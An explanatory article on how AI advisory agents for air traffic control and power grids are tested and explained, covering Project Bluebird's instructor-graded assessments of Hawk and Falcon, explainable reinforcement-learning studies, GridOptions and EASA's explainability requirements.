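Counting how often aircraft come too close is not enough to tell good advice from bad, because controllers learn to keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responds late or the weather changes. Two aircraft may pass safely after an instruction that would have put them in danger under different conditions.

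Project Bluebird bases its assessment of AI agents on controller training. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which manages en route air traffic over the UK. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted NATS's five-month course for trainee controllers to test the agents. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises. They then control traffic in three unseen half-hour exercises while instructors grade their safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring airspace. An assessor reads the instructors' reports and makes the final judgement.

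The researchers tested Hawk, an agent that follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon, which searches for efficient routes by repeatedly adjusting its plans. In January 2025, Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas and Falcon was unsatisfactory in all but coordination. That August, a revised Hawk was satisfactory in everything except safety. The assessors found that both agents had kept aircraft the required distance apart, so a simulator that counted only losses of separation would have recorded no safety failures. But they also found that both agents had repeatedly failed to ensure that the aircraft would stay apart.

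The instructors agreed with one another reasonably well. At least seven of them independently graded each of 19 recordings, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.59. They were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading human trainees.

Instructors scored Hawk's controlling higher than Falcon's, partly because Hawk used techniques they recognised. Familiar techniques are useful if controllers will have to predict the agent, but a safe, unfamiliar solution might lose marks. Researchers who want to know whether advice is safe should ask instructors to grade its safety separately from how conventional it looks.

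Neither Hawk nor Falcon used reinforcement learning, and the tests involved no explanations. Bluebird does provide a method for judging advice, and ARTIMATION and MAHALO had no such method. If instructors labelled each recommendation as safe or unsafe before an experiment, researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR, the two ratios for appropriate reliance, for working controllers.

MAHALO's simulator paused after each decision so that controllers could rate the advice. Researchers could use the same pause to ask SAGAT questions about the traffic and counterfactual questions, such as what the program would advise if one aircraft were ten miles farther away.

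ARTIMATION tested only 11 experts and 10 students. With samples this small, a comparison of how much each group benefits from an explanation has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 1.2 standard deviations. Several control centres would have to run the same experiment to detect a smaller, more realistic difference. Simulators can't fully reproduce accountability because nobody is on board the aircraft, but controllers still feel some of it. One ARTIMATION participant was reluctant to accept a solution that wasn't his own, because he might not be able to recover quickly if it went wrong.

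### Explaining reinforcement learning to controllers

Bluebird's researchers have also trained a reinforcement-learning agent to turn aircraft and change their altitude. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study, considers how to explain this agent in a hypothetical trial over London, where a controller could accept, change or override each recommendation. The agent's network is small, with about 8,320 adjustable numbers, but its decisions are still opaque. Two of the candidate methods resemble reward decomposition and perturbation. Researchers would analyse the parts of the reward (keeping aircraft apart, staying on route and avoiding needless instructions) or change details of individual aircraft. Two others use numbers that the agent already produces:

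- the future reward that the agent expects, as a warning when it drops suddenly
- how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities over the possible actions, as a sign of how uncertain it is.

The expected reward is attractive because a controller can read a single number quickly. But it also falls when the agent predicts a detour, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean danger. Researchers would have to check it against what happens in real traffic before controllers could use it as a safety warning. The dispatcher's slow data feed is another problem in the case study. A gap in radar coverage or an outdated flight plan could make the advice unreliable with no obvious sign on the screen.

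These methods are still under investigation, and the trial is a scenario for discussion. In the case study, the agent has completed Bluebird's training assessment, but Carvell and colleagues report results only for Hawk and Falcon. Elsewhere, the case study leaves open whether a reinforcement-learning agent should take the same assessment.

Hamm's 2026 thesis, *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, comes closer to a direct test. Hamm applied three explanation methods to agents that resolve conflicts in a simulator. Saliency maps marked the aircraft that most influenced a decision, and heat maps showed which action the policy would take in different situations. The third method used readable rules that showed whether an agent was giving priority to its route or to avoiding other aircraft.

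Hamm tested the methods with 26 people from industry and science and reports that understanding improved by 19% to 61%, depending on the task. Trust rose by only 0.22 on a five-point scale. The gain in understanding is encouraging because the methods explained learned policies rather than a search program. But the participants were not necessarily controllers, and the results don't establish what would happen in a busy control room.

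### Power grids and railways

Comparable experiments are harder to find for power grids and railways. AI4REALNET, a European project, covers both along with air traffic. Its framework, by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, describes four ways for AI to support operators: explaining its advice, letting them explore alternatives, prompting them to reflect, and showing them patterns in their own decisions. The researchers illustrate the framework by applying it to an existing framework, which clarifies the design but is not evidence that operators decide better.

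They also describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool to enter service in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It searches for a varied set of good options and presents evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one to accept or reject. This is meant to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance by making operators compare the options themselves, although the comparison takes time. An experiment could test whether this works by giving one group of grid operators the single best option and another group the full set, including some cases in which the top option is unsafe, and scoring both groups' decisions.

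Svensson, Borell and Osvalder surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (2026). The operators saw automation as essential for balancing a less predictable power supply, but worried about its reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some were hesitant about new tools because they had dealt with too many in the past. An explanation in another window could add to that problem, even if operators found it clear when they studied it by itself.

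### What EASA asks of explanations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the ability to give people information about how an AI application produces its results. The information must be understandable, reliable and relevant, with a level of detail and timing that suit the situation. A false but plausible reason would be unreliable, and the timing of ARTIMATION's storyboard would probably be unsuitable for a controller with seconds to decide.

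The definition doesn't include a test or a pass mark, so a supplier might offer only satisfaction ratings as proof that an explanation is understandable. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* notes that EASA distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that collaborates with one, and expects more explanation from the second kind. EASA also holds that placing a human in the loop is not enough.

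The detailed rules are not yet final. EASA has responded to the European Union's AI Act by proposing specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that a second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains. Britain's separate regulator has no established route for approving reinforcement-learning advice in live airspace, according to the Bluebird case study.
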